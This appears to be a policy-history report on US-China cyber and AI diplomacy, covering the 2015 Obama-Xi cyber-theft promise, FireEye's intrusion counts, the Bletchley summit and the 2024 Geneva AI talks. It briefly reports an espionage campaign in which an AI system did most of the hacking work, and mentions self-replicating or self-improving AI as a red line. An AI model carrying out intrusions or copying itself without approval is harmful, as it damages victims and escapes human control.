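Each government published its own list of results from the visit, the White House in *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015) and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015). Both lists include the key commitment that neither government "will conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The sentence is the same in both apart from which country comes first, so on this point the separate lists worked as a joint statement.

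The two presidents also made the promise at a joint news conference, transcribed in the American Presidency Project's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015). Obama limited it to theft for commercial advantage, but Xi, in the English version of his remarks, renounced online theft of intellectual property without that condition.

Under this condition, whether a theft broke the promise depended on the hacker's purpose. China would have kept its promise if one of its agencies stole the plans of a fighter jet for the air force, but not if the agency passed the same files to a maker of airliners. The promise did not cover the theft of the personnel files, nor would it cover a break-in at a power company to prepare for sabotage. The word "knowingly" also allowed a government to say that it was unaware of what its contractors did outside their government work.

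The terms suited Washington. Obama said at the news conference that the US government did not engage in economic espionage for commercial gain, so by his account the promise required nothing new of the United States. China was accepting an American distinction between proper and improper spying, under which the kind that American agencies practised was proper. In return, as far as outsiders could see, China got a visit without sanctions. Obama kept the threat of sanctions in place. He told reporters that the question was now "are words followed by actions", and that he would use sanctions against hackers for past or future crimes.

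### The ministers' dialogue and the hotline

The two governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime, and to have ministers meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side responded. The US attorney general and the secretary of homeland security led the American side. The Chinese delegation included the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, so some participants presumably had knowledge of the hacking that they could not discuss.

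At the first meeting, in December 2015, ministers adopted guidelines on what a request should contain and how quickly the other side should reply, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015). Officials rehearsed some scenarios together the following April. The second meeting took place in Beijing in June 2016, although the American homeland security secretary stayed home after a mass shooting in Orlando. An American official quoted in Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) saw it as a good sign that China still sent senior officials.

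The hotline took longer to set up, about fifteen months, though it originally had the modest purpose of letting officials raise problems with requests for help. The presidents promised it in September 2015, and in December their ministers agreed to work out what it was for. The Diplomat's *China-US Talks on Cybercrime* (2016) reported that officials settled its scope and procedures in June 2016 and hoped to test it before September. Ministers welcomed its launch at their third meeting, in December 2016. At that pace, the AI incident channel agreed in September 2026 would open at the end of 2027.

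The two sides repeated the 2015 promise in full under President Donald Trump, when his attorney general, Jeff Sessions, met the same Chinese minister, Guo Shengkun, in October 2017. The U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue* (2017) also records their intention to keep using the hotline, by then for "significant cybersecurity incidents", and to meet again in 2018, but that meeting did not take place.

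It is hard to judge how useful any of this was. In December 2016 ministers planned to continue a joint status report on cybercrime cases, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016), but their published summary does not give the number of requests, replies or calls.

### The G20 and the United Nations

In November 2015 the G20 leaders, meeting in Turkey, affirmed that no country should conduct or support the digital theft of trade secrets to help its companies. The G20 wording, as reproduced by Lawfare, closely follows the September text but omits the word "knowingly". Obama said the United States had drafted it, according to the Washington Examiner's *G20 leaders get tough on cyber espionage*. China could no longer describe the rule as a private concession to Washington, but the leaders attached no dialogue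 or hotline to it.

People often group these texts with 11 voluntary UN norms from the same year for how states should behave online, none of which covers commercial theft. Experts from 20 countries, including China and the United States, recommended the norms in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015), finished in June 2015, three months before the Obama-Xi promise. Under the norm that has mattered most since, a state should not conduct or knowingly support activity, contrary to its obligations under international law, that intentionally damages critical infrastructure, such as power and water, or impairs its use. This was an American priority, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report* counted its adoption as a US success. Both governments welcomed the experts' report in their September lists.

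The infrastructure norm has a gap too. It covers damage and impairment, but hackers can enter a power company's network, learn how to shut it down, and wait for years without damaging anything.

### What FireEye counted

The most detailed public evidence on whether China kept its promise comes from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye. FireEye reviewed 72 groups that it believed worked from China or served Chinese state interests, using its investigations for clients, its monitoring of customers' networks and data from its security products. It found that these groups had broken into networks 262 times between early 2013 and mid-2016. Of those break-ins, 182 were at American organisations and the rest were in 25 other countries.

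FireEye's monthly count of active break-ins fell from more than 60 in February 2013 to a handful in April 2016, according to China Watch Canada's *Chinese hacking activity down sharply* (2016). The fall began in mid-2014, over a year before the two presidents met. The count dropped further just before Xi's visit, and FireEye suggested that Beijing might have arranged this drop to avoid bad publicity. According to the Reuters story carried by Fortune, the total fall was 90 per cent in two years and was steepest in the summer before the visit.

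If 262 break-ins took place over about forty months, new ones averaged fewer than seven a month, so a monthly figure above 60 almost certainly counts every intrusion still under way. An intrusion that lasted six months would be counted six times. The monthly figure would therefore fall if victims got better at removing intruders, even if just as many tried to get in. The figures for the last months are also likely to be too low, because many break-ins come to light long after they begin. That delay can't explain a decline that began two years before publication, but it may make the spring of 2016 look calmer than it was.

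FireEye also saw only its own customers, and only groups that it had already linked to China. It acknowledged that its coverage varied by region with its customer base. It would therefore miss a new group using unfamiliar tools, or a victim that hired a competitor or no one at all. But FireEye sold protection against Chinese hackers and had little commercial reason to announce that there were fewer of them. Consistent with FireEye's findings, the security companies CrowdStrike and Kaspersky saw Chinese groups turning to targets in Russia, India, Japan and South Korea.

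A deeper problem is that FireEye counted break-ins, while the promise was about motives. Its 262 cases include government agencies as well as companies. In one break-in it described from after the promise, a group collected files on navigational software at an American technology company, apparently preparing to take them. Such software could serve an army or a manufacturer, and FireEye conceded that it could not tell which without knowing where the data ended up. In several other cases it saw hackers install backdoors but did not see them take anything. The Obama administration would not certify China's compliance either. An official said in June 2016 that the administration was still assessing it.

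### Why the hacking fell

FireEye's own timeline helps to test the possible causes.

| Date | Event | Timing relative to the fall |
|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | The security company Mandiant, later part of FireEye, exposes a Chinese army hacking unit | More than a year before it began |
| February 2014 | Xi sets up and heads a leading group on internet security | A few months before |
| May 2014 | The United States indicts five officers of that unit | Weeks before |
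| Mid-2014 | Break-ins begin to decline | |
| April 2015 | Obama authorises sanctions for hacking | Well after it began |
| August to September 2015 | Newspapers report that sanctions are near | Around the further drop before Xi's visit |
| 25 September 2015 | Obama and Xi make their promise | More than a year after it began |
| 31 December 2015 | China places military cyber operations under a new Strategic Support Force | About 18 months after it began |

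The indictments fit the timing best. According to China Watch Canada, American officials said in late 2015 that the Chinese army had scaled back its commercial hacking after the charges, though these officials were judging their own policy. Nobody could arrest the five men charged, so it is a little odd that the charges would restrain an army. Perhaps it mattered more that Washington had shown it could identify individual officers and was willing to name them.

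Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces is harder to date. The new Strategic Support Force came far too late to have started the decline. But Xi had been centralising control over cyber operations since early 2014, and since 2012 he had been pursuing officials who used state resources for their own purposes. An officer who took money from a friendly company to steal designs would have had good reason to stop. The reorganisation could also have kept activity low in 2016, while units moved and commanders changed. If so, the hacking should have picked up again once the new structure settled.

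Another possibility is that the work passed to more careful hackers. FireEye found no coordinated change of methods. One group used the same tools from mid-2014 to June 2016 against chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States, and another replaced its tools only after a public report had exposed one of them. But FireEye could report only on groups it could see. American charges from December 2018 provide a better test. Prosecutors alleged that since about 2014, hackers working with the Ministry of State Security had been breaking into companies that run other firms' computer systems and using that access to reach the clients. Clients can mistake such an intruder for the contractor doing its job. If the charges are right, this quieter campaign started in roughly the year FireEye's count began to fall, so part of the decline probably reflected a change in who did the hacking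 and how.

China's promise cannot have caused a fall in intrusions that began a year earlier, and FireEye concluded that it was one point in a longer series of changes. But governments often adjust their conduct while they are negotiating, and the drop in the summer of 2015 may have been part of what China was offering. The promise may also have helped to keep the number of intrusions low for a year or so afterwards. The evidence fits that view, but it would look much the same if the threat of sanctions had produced these effects without the promise.

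### The breakdown in 2018

In March 2018 the office of the US Trade Representative found that the Chinese government had conducted and supported hacking of American companies for commercial gain. In November it reported that the hacking had continued and had become more frequent and sophisticated. The office was making the case for Trump's tariffs and had a strong incentive to find a breach, but the intelligence agencies agreed with it. Also that November, Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement.

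Not all of that year's indictments support the charge. In October 2018 prosecutors accused Chinese intelligence officers and their hackers of stealing the design of a jet engine for commercial airliners. Xi had renounced this kind of theft, but the alleged conduct ran from 2010 to May 2015, before he did so.

The December charges, against Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, are stronger evidence, because the alleged hacking continued into 2018. Rod Rosenstein, the deputy attorney general, said the hacking violated China's 2015 commitment. But prosecutors charged the two men with conspiracy to hack, wire fraud and identity theft, not with economic espionage or theft of trade secrets, both of which they had charged in 2014. It is much easier to show that someone took a company's files than to show which Chinese firm the files were meant for.

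China's foreign ministry denied the charges and demanded that the United States drop them. It accused the United States of inventing facts and said it had long been an open secret that American agencies hacked foreign governments, companies and individuals. The ministry had given much the same answer in 2013, when it called Mandiant's report irresponsible. The counter-accusation gained force that year, after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents on American surveillance. The state-run Global Times wrote in a 2014 editorial, quoted by FireEye, that his disclosures had shown American "hypocrisy and arrogance".

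### How the agreement scores

The agreement meets the working standard better than most of what came before it. Both governments published the same commitment, as the first condition requires, and some conduct would clearly break it. But the commitment covers only hacking done with a particular intent, so each alleged breach becomes an argument about what the hacker wanted.

The promise required China to give up something valuable, but by Obama's account it required nothing of the United States. If China stopped complying, it risked little beyond its reputation and a renewed threat of sanctions. That threat was strongest in September 2015, before Xi had agreed to anything.

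Outsiders could check compliance more closely than is usual for a promise about secret activity, because the victims were private companies that wanted to know who had stolen from them. But FireEye had an American client base and looked for Chinese groups, and no comparable study counted American intrusions into Chinese companies. Beijing could therefore dismiss the findings as one side judging the other. A promise about AI would face the same difficulty if only American companies published incidents.

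### Hacking accusations in 2025 and 2026

Neither government has formally withdrawn the promise, but most of their recent disputes concern hacking that it never covered. American officials say a Chinese group known as Volt Typhoon has entered the networks of power grids and water plants so it could disrupt them if China moved against Taiwan. These intrusions have not caused outages, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, so China could argue that they do not breach even the UN norm on infrastructure. Another campaign, Salt Typhoon, was ordinary rather than commercial spying, in which hackers entered American telephone networks and may have exposed the phone data of nearly every American.

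China has made detailed accusations of its own. In April 2025 police in the north-eastern city of Harbin named three people as NSA agents and accused them of attacking the computer systems of the Asian Winter Games. That October the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of hacking the centre that keeps China's official time.

AI has made hacking faster. In November 2025 Anthropic, an American AI company, disclosed an espionage campaign in which hackers linked to China had an AI system do most of the work. They targeted 30 organisations and broke into several. The 2015 wording would still apply to such theft, since it covers any theft by computer for commercial advantage.

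American pressure has weakened since 2015, when the threat of sanctions helped produce a promise about hacking. According to CSIS, the Trump administration shelved planned sanctions over Salt Typhoon in December 2025 because officials feared endangering their trade deal with China.

Trump then cast doubt on the distinction behind the 2015 agreement. He told reporters on the flight home from the May 2026 summit in Beijing that he had raised cyberattacks with Xi and that Xi had brought up American attacks on China. "What they do, we do too," he said, according to the transcript in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Speaks to Reporters On Board Air Force One* (2026), and added that the United States spied "like hell" on China. When a reporter asked about Chinese code in American infrastructure, he replied, "you don't know that", but called it "very possible". Nextgov's *Trump says he and Xi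 discussed cyberattacks and spying between US, China* (2026) said his account hinted that Beijing had acknowledged some of its own hacking, which Chinese officials routinely deny, but there is no other evidence that it did.

Trump was franker about espionage here than most presidents have been, and what he said was probably true. But when Fox News asked about protecting American intellectual property, he answered similarly, "We do things, and they do things." Raw Story's *'Like we've changed sides'* (2026) reports that this alarmed Sue Gordon, a former deputy director of national intelligence who served in his first term. Obama had obtained China's promise by insisting that the United States did not steal trade secrets for its companies. American officials who now accuse China of breaking that promise will have to explain what Trump meant.

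## Bletchley Park, November 2023: both governments at one summit

The United States and China negotiated their 2015 cyber agreement directly, but their first common text on the dangers of frontier AI came from a British event, the AI Safety Summit held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended. American and Chinese officials spoke from the same stage, and both governments endorsed the declaration that Britain published there. It is hard to infer either government's intentions from its participation, because governments go to summits for many reasons.

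### The invitation

James Cleverly, the British foreign secretary, confirmed in September 2023 that Britain had invited China to the summit. According to HuffPost UK, he argued that Britain could not protect its public from AI if it excluded one of the leading nations in the field. The timing was awkward because MPs were arguing over an allegation that a parliamentary researcher had spied for China, which he denied. Iain Duncan Smith, a former leader of the governing Conservative Party, wanted China kept out because it was not part of the "free world".

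A week before the summit, Liz Truss, Rishi Sunak's predecessor as prime minister, asked him to withdraw China's invitation. *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023) quotes her as saying that "no reasonable person" expected China to abide by anything agreed at such a summit. Sunak answered that any serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. Truss assumed that the summit would produce obligations China could break, but it produced almost none.

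China accepted the invitation, but British ministers were not sure that it would send anyone. On 17 October the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced chips, and China's foreign ministry accused it of violating the principles of a market economy. The next day Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of China's principles that opposes "unilateral coercive measures". Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) suggested that Beijing was keeping open the option of withdrawing at the last minute.

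China sent a delegation to the summit two weeks after the new American chip rules. Beijing has often cancelled military talks to protest against American actions, so its decision to attend is some evidence that it wanted something from the summit. It may also have found it easier to attend as Britain's guest than to meet the Americans alone.

### What Raimondo and Wu said

Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, whose department had just issued the chip rules, said in *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023* (Raimondo, 2023) that the most advanced AI was dangerous because people could misuse it and because it might not operate as its makers intended. She said that "even as nations compete vigorously" they had to look for global solutions, and recalled that the superpowers had cooperated in the nuclear age. Her prepared text did not name China, but it called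 on every country to keep dangerous AI out of "the wrong hands". That phrase could refer to terrorists, but it would also serve to justify her department's chip controls.

Wu Zhaohui, the vice-minister of science and technology, had been an AI researcher at a leading Chinese university. RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023) reports that he called for a system to test AI according to its level of risk and said that AI must always remain under human control. Coulter, Sandle and James reported for Reuters that he also said countries of every size have equal rights to develop AI, developers should share it on open-source terms, and China was willing to talk to all sides.

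Much of Wu's speech repeats, almost word for word, the text Xi had launched two weeks earlier, published by the Chinese Consulate General in Sydney as *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The speech is therefore good evidence of a position Beijing had already settled, but not of how it responded to anything it heard in England.

Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, thought two of Wu's points were aimed at the United States. He told Henshall and Gordon (2023), in *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, that "equal rights" alluded to the chip restrictions. The defence of open release also suited China, which benefits from models that anyone can download, at a time when some Western experts had begun to worry about their misuse. The same day, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired a discussion of unpredictable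 advances in AI. According to the summary published in the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), open models have some benefits, but nobody can withdraw a dangerous one after its release.

### What the declaration says

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) covers highly capable general-purpose models and narrower systems that could do comparable harm. It warns of intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control", especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. It also warns that the models' most significant capabilities carry the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

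In October, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* that Sunak, the summit's host, was pressing other governments to adopt that language. By endorsing the declaration, China still went further than it had two weeks before in Xi's initiative, which mentions "unpredictable risks" but not catastrophe.

The commitments are much weaker than the warning. The 28 countries and the European Union "resolve" to work together and to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks of frontier AI. Each will build its own policies, which may differ with national circumstances. They also support an international research network on frontier AI safety and look forward to meeting again in 2024.

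The declaration clearly meets only the first of the four conditions for a meaningful statement, that both governments commit to the same text. It is hard to think of conduct that would breach the declaration, since a government that passed no law could say that its national circumstances did not call for one. Outsiders could check little beyond whether a country attended the next summit. The declaration also leaves out military AI.

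Josephine Teo, a Singaporean minister, chaired a session on loss of control. Its summary says that governments might need to restrict or even pause some frontier development while safety research continues. The session went further than the declaration but could not affect it, because the governments had agreed the declaration's text before the summit opened. The summary doesn't identify who supported a pause, so it doesn't show American or Chinese views on one.

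### The second day

On 2 November a smaller group made a more practical agreement, also voluntary, to test new models before and after their release. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten national governments, the European Union and ten companies as participants. The list includes the United States but not China or the Chinese companies that sent people to the summit, Alibaba and Tencent. The participating governments planned to develop common testing methods and to share results when they could do so safely.

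China was one of eighteen signatories of the declaration missing from the list, along with India and Brazil. But Sunak presented the agreement as one among "like-minded" governments, and his deputy, Oliver Dowden, had said that it might not be appropriate for China to join some sessions. China's science ministry later declined to say why it had not agreed to the testing plan, and it is unclear whether anyone had asked China to agree.

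China did support the day's other main result, a report on the state of the science led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Every country present supported the report, according to the UK Government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak compared the plan to the UN's climate science panel and said that each country had committed to nominate experts.

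Accounts of Wu's attendance conflict. Forrest and Devlin had written beforehand that Britain would not invite Chinese officials to the second day, and on that day Reuters reported that the talks had not included them. On 3 November the Chinese science ministry said that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting. The Japan Times (2023) noted that he was absent from the official handshakes and the group photograph.

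Both accounts may be partly right. Sunak was scheduled to meet a small group while Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, led separate meetings of ministers. Wu could have joined the ministers and missed the session on testing. The British government refused to comment on individual countries, so this remains a guess.

### What Washington announced on its own

On 30 October, two days before the summit opened, Biden signed an executive order on AI. Raimondo told the delegates that the order directed her department to ask frontier developers what they were doing to test and secure their next models. She also announced a US AI Safety Institute, which would develop standards and test models, and a formal partnership with the new British institute. Vice-President Kamala Harris gave a speech on the administration's AI policy on the summit's first day and joined the talks on the second.

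British officials insisted that they welcomed all this. In June, Sunak had sought Biden's support for the summit, and BNN Bloomberg (2023) took this as a sign that Britain was the junior partner. An analyst quoted by GZERO Media credited Sunak with a great event but called Biden's order the most detailed set of AI policies that any US administration had produced. The G7, a group of rich democracies that excludes China, also published a code of conduct for AI developers that week.

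None of these measures depended on the declaration or on China signing it. The United States would have issued the executive order and set up the safety institute even if Wu had stayed in Beijing, so neither resulted from the two governments' agreement.

### Four readings of the shared stage

Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council offered the hopeful interpretation. In *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (Hall and Ray, 2023), they say the declaration shows that countries across the ideological spectrum are worried about AI and accept that none can solve the problem alone. On this reading, the two governments' views of the risk had converged, which would require that their officials believed what they endorsed and meant the same thing by it.

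The second requirement is not trivial, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security" (Sheehan 2024, *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*). Senior Chinese leaders had promised safe and controllable AI for years, but the context suggested that they mostly meant national security and state control. If their fears have converged with American ones, we would expect both governments to restrict their own developers because of frontier risks and to keep discussing those risks when relations are bad.

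Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Henshall and Gordon that such cooperation does not require friendship. He cited the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union both supported during the Cold War. Drexel doubted that the precedent would hold, because American diplomats complain that China subordinates common problems, such as climate change, to its wider rivalry with Washington. He also said that if China's leaders decided that chip controls had made it impossible to keep pace, they might support strict international safety rules to slow the Americans down. From the outside, this motive would look like fear of AI.

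A more sceptical view is that both governments endorsed an undemanding text to please their host. The Lowy Institute's *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit* called the outcome a collection of "commonplace platitudes", and Truss had expected China to ignore whatever it signed. This view assumes only that endorsing the text required no sacrifice and that British goodwill was worth having. The first assumption is plainly true. The second is plausible for the United States, which was supporting an ally, and for China, which could do a favour for a prime minister in need of a success. Even Hall and Ray concede that 27 countries may find it easier to unite over vague long-term risks than over present disputes. If this view is right, neither government's policy should change after the summit, and their interest should fade once Sunak is no longer the host.

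Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, emphasises China's concern for status. Chinese officials had repeatedly said they feared exclusion from international rule-making, and endorsing the declaration secured them a place in the discussions whether or not they shared its concerns. This explanation assumes that Beijing expected such meetings to shape the rules. If it is right, China will attend wherever it can participate fully, promote its own initiative and the United Nations, and object to smaller groups of American allies. It would behave the same way in talks on other subjects, such as shipping or fisheries.

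Bob Seely, a Conservative MP who favoured a harder line on China, welcomed the invitation but saw a risk that Beijing would "see what everyone is up to, and then do their own thing". He was describing attendance as a way to learn what the other side thinks. That could be the main motive only if participants heard things they could not have read at home and delegates could pass them on to people with power. A government that came to learn would probably send technical people, seek access to closed sessions and promise little in public. This motive is not necessarily hostile. Sheehan argues that before the two sides can cooperate technically on safety, each must recognise that the other sees a common threat, and officials can hardly find that out without listening to each other.

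### Signs that separate the readings

A government can have several of these motives at once, and its ministries may have different ones. Six signs help show which motive matters most at any AI summit that both governments attend.

| Sign | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Rank and ministry of the delegate | A regulator suggests plans to act, a diplomat an interest in the rules, and a scientist an interest in learning | Protocol and diaries also decide who travels |
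| Presence at closed sessions | These offer information but little publicity, so they attract governments that want to learn | The host decides who may enter |
| Signing as against attending | A government that came only to listen has no need to sign | It shows little when every participant signs |
| Reporting at home | A worried government has reason to explain the danger, while one that wants status will describe its own role | Foreign-language editions are written for foreigners |
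| Follow-up meetings | A gesture to the host should end with the summit | The two sides may have planned the meetings earlier |
| Changes in domestic policy | Real concern should lead to rules that burden a country's own developers | The changes may have separate, domestic causes |

### The signs at Bletchley

Washington sent its vice-president and a cabinet secretary, while Beijing sent Wu, a vice-minister. China could have sent someone more senior if it had wanted as much prestige as possible. Wu's ministry had taken an early interest in AI risk, and in 2021 its expert committee on AI had called for AI to stay under human control. But the Cyberspace Administration writes the rules for chatbots, so Wu could report what he heard but not act on much of it. A few months earlier he had told a Beijing conference that ChatGPT would bring a "new industrial revolution", according to CSIS's *Brain-Computer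 Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development*. Reuters reported that foreign ministry officials, scientists and company representatives would accompany him, which would suit a government that wanted both to learn and to influence the rules.

The closed sessions are mostly evidence about Britain, which controlled the guest list. China's reaction is more informative. Its science ministry told reporters that Wu had attended the second day's meeting, a fact Britain had not acknowledged. If the delegation had come only to listen, it would have had little reason to correct the record.

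China's signature on the summit declaration adds almost no information beyond its decision to attend. Gale and Xing (2023) report in *AI in spotlight as UK summit gets underway* that every nation present signed, and the governments had settled the wording in advance. A country that objected to it would probably not have attended.

Chinese media coverage supports the status reading. On the summit's first day, Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* described how the delegation had promoted Xi's initiative and called for a greater voice for developing countries, but it did not mention the declaration. *Global Summit Calls for Working Together for AI Safety* (Tang, 2023), in the official Science and Technology Daily, explained the declaration and its warning about frontier models, and also reported compliments from Western figures on China's presence. The word "catastrophic"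 appears there only in a remark by a European commissioner. Both articles were in English, though, so they show what Beijing wanted foreigners to read more than what it told its own public. Like the Xinhua article, Raimondo's prepared speech did not mention the declaration.

The follow-up was better than one would expect if the summit had been only a gesture. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #5* reports that Biden and Xi agreed to open government talks on AI two weeks after the summit. Leaders' meetings usually take longer than that to prepare, so Bletchley is unlikely to have been the main cause of the agreement. Two prominent Chinese computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, became senior advisers to Bengio's report. China also kept talking to Britain after Sunak lost office. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence*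 (2025) records a May 2025 meeting in Beijing that the head of the ministry's arms control department co-chaired.

Domestic policy offers the best evidence of convergence, though it did not at first. In October 2023 a Chinese standards committee published draft security requirements for chatbots and similar services. Developers would have to check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, with 96 per cent passing, and put 1,000 test questions to the finished model. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*, a newsletter from a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety, notes that the draft dealt with matters such as political content, discrimination and privacy, not frontier risks. An ethics review scheme that took effect that December came closer to addressing those risks by requiring outside experts to review some highly autonomous systems before they were developed.

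Chinese scientists were ahead of their government in warning about AI risk. Gao Wen has briefed the party's top leaders on AI. In a 2021 paper, he and his co-authors warned that AI systems could improve themselves until they far surpassed people, and that the result would be catastrophic without countermeasures. Days before Bletchley, Yao joined Bengio and other scientists in calling for governments to register frontier models and for large companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics. Drexel suspected that Chinese officials had approved Yao's participation, either because they shared the concern or because talk of safety would give China time to catch up.

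The clearest official move came in July 2024, when the Communist Party called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan notes that the phrase appeared in a section on public safety, near food safety and biosecurity, while a separate section dealt with online content. That placement suggests the leadership had large-scale physical dangers in mind. But in its own explanation the party cited jobs and privacy, and when Sheehan wrote that August, China had not announced an equivalent of the British and American safety institutes.

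Status therefore explains China's conduct at Bletchley better than the other readings do. The case for convergence rests mainly on what Chinese scientists and the party wrote before and after the summit, and Sheehan himself did not treat the signature as definitive evidence. The learning motive is the hardest to judge, because any report Wu wrote for his superiors is not public.

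## Direct talks under Biden: Woodside, Geneva and Lima, 2023 to 2024

On 15 November 2023, two weeks after US and Chinese officials shared a stage at Bletchley Park, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. Officials met once, in Geneva in May 2024, and the meeting went badly. That November, in Lima, the two presidents agreed on a one-sentence statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is the main result of Biden's AI diplomacy with China, and observers still disagree about its value.

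### Woodside

The two governments released a joint statement on climate change around the time of the summit, but they issued separate accounts of their agreement on AI. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) says the leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" and to improve AI safety through government talks. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) lists "China-U.S. government talks on AI" among several areas for dialogue and cooperation, without mentioning risk or safety in connection with them. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the agreement modest and the Chinese account the vaguer of the two.

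Biden told reporters that experts from both countries would discuss "risk and safety issues", according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden in a Press Conference* (2023). The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi Gives a Readout on the Common Understandings and Outcomes* (2023) gives Foreign Minister Wang Yi's list of results, which puts the AI talks under global governance, next to climate change, and military and security matters under a separate heading. Xi also told Biden that American export controls and sanctions were depriving the Chinese people of their right to development. The Americans had announced talks about the dangers of AI, but China's announcement covered AI in general, which could easily include chips.

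Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later told the Los Angeles Times that Xi and Wang had privately seemed convinced that the technology required some cooperation, but felt much less urgency than the Americans and expected a long process (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Sullivan has an interest in presenting Woodside as a success, but his remark about urgency doesn't help that case, and it fits what the Chinese published.

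### The unofficial talks behind the agreement

AI had reached the presidents' agenda partly through Track II dialogues. One participant, a former American official, said AI probably would not have been among the summit's seven planned results without them, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). The participant argued that because the subject was so complicated, officials on both sides had to become comfortable with it before they would recommend it to their leaders.

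This is the best available evidence that the dialogues influenced the two governments, and it comes from an anonymous participant who was praising their own work. More concretely, the participant said that the American members met Pentagon officials before a session in Thailand in May 2024 and planned to meet them again afterwards, and that former officials brief their old colleagues "over a beer". The participant only hoped that the Chinese members did the same, so the evidence of influence is stronger for the US government than for the Chinese government.

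The group had been discussing AI since about 2018. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, joined around 2020 and found that the two sides misunderstood each other about autonomous weapons until each wrote down its definitions. In one exercise, a fictional country's weapon killed another country's pilot because the weapon's algorithm had failed. The players concluded that nobody would believe it was an accident. The American members used the result to argue for detailed testing standards and rules on investigating accidents, whereas the Chinese members had preferred general principles.

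These conversations could be rough. In a discussion of acceptable error rates, a Chinese official proposed a safety level of 75 per cent. When the Americans asked about the other 25 per cent, he replied, perhaps joking, that it might mean one dead American.

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a separate dialogue on AI and national security for seven years. R. David Edelman, one of its American participants, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that such talks let governments explore an idea while keeping "total deniability". He added that officials rarely have time to discuss one subject for a hundred hours, so they rely on outsiders to do some of the thinking. His colleague Ryan Hass, who has worked on China in the US government, said that several meetings might seem to achieve nothing before one achieved a great deal. Neither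 man pointed to a government decision that began in the dialogue.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists, mostly from universities and AI laboratories. In March 2024 a group that included Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio met in Beijing and agreed on several "red lines", including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Chinese officials showed little sign of having taken this up when their delegation met the Americans in Geneva two months later.

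### Geneva

Wang Yi and the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, agreed in April 2024 to hold the meeting, according to Martina and Hunnicutt's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*. It took place on 14 May. Tarun Chhabra, the White House's senior director for technology and national security, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the US team, which included Commerce Department officials. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese team, which included officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning agency, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

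American officials tried to lower expectations before the Geneva meeting. They told reporters that they wanted to exchange views on the technical risks of AI, how each country was dealing with them, and the role of international governance. They were "not looking to develop a joint statement", according to Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss 'AI Risk'* (2024). They also ruled out joint research and said that American technology protection policies were "not up for negotiation". The United States would therefore not negotiate over export controls, although the Commerce Department, which administers them, sent staff to the meeting.

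The governments published separate accounts the next day. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said the United States had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", but gave no examples. According to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, the phrase probably referred to surveillance, disinformation and human rights.

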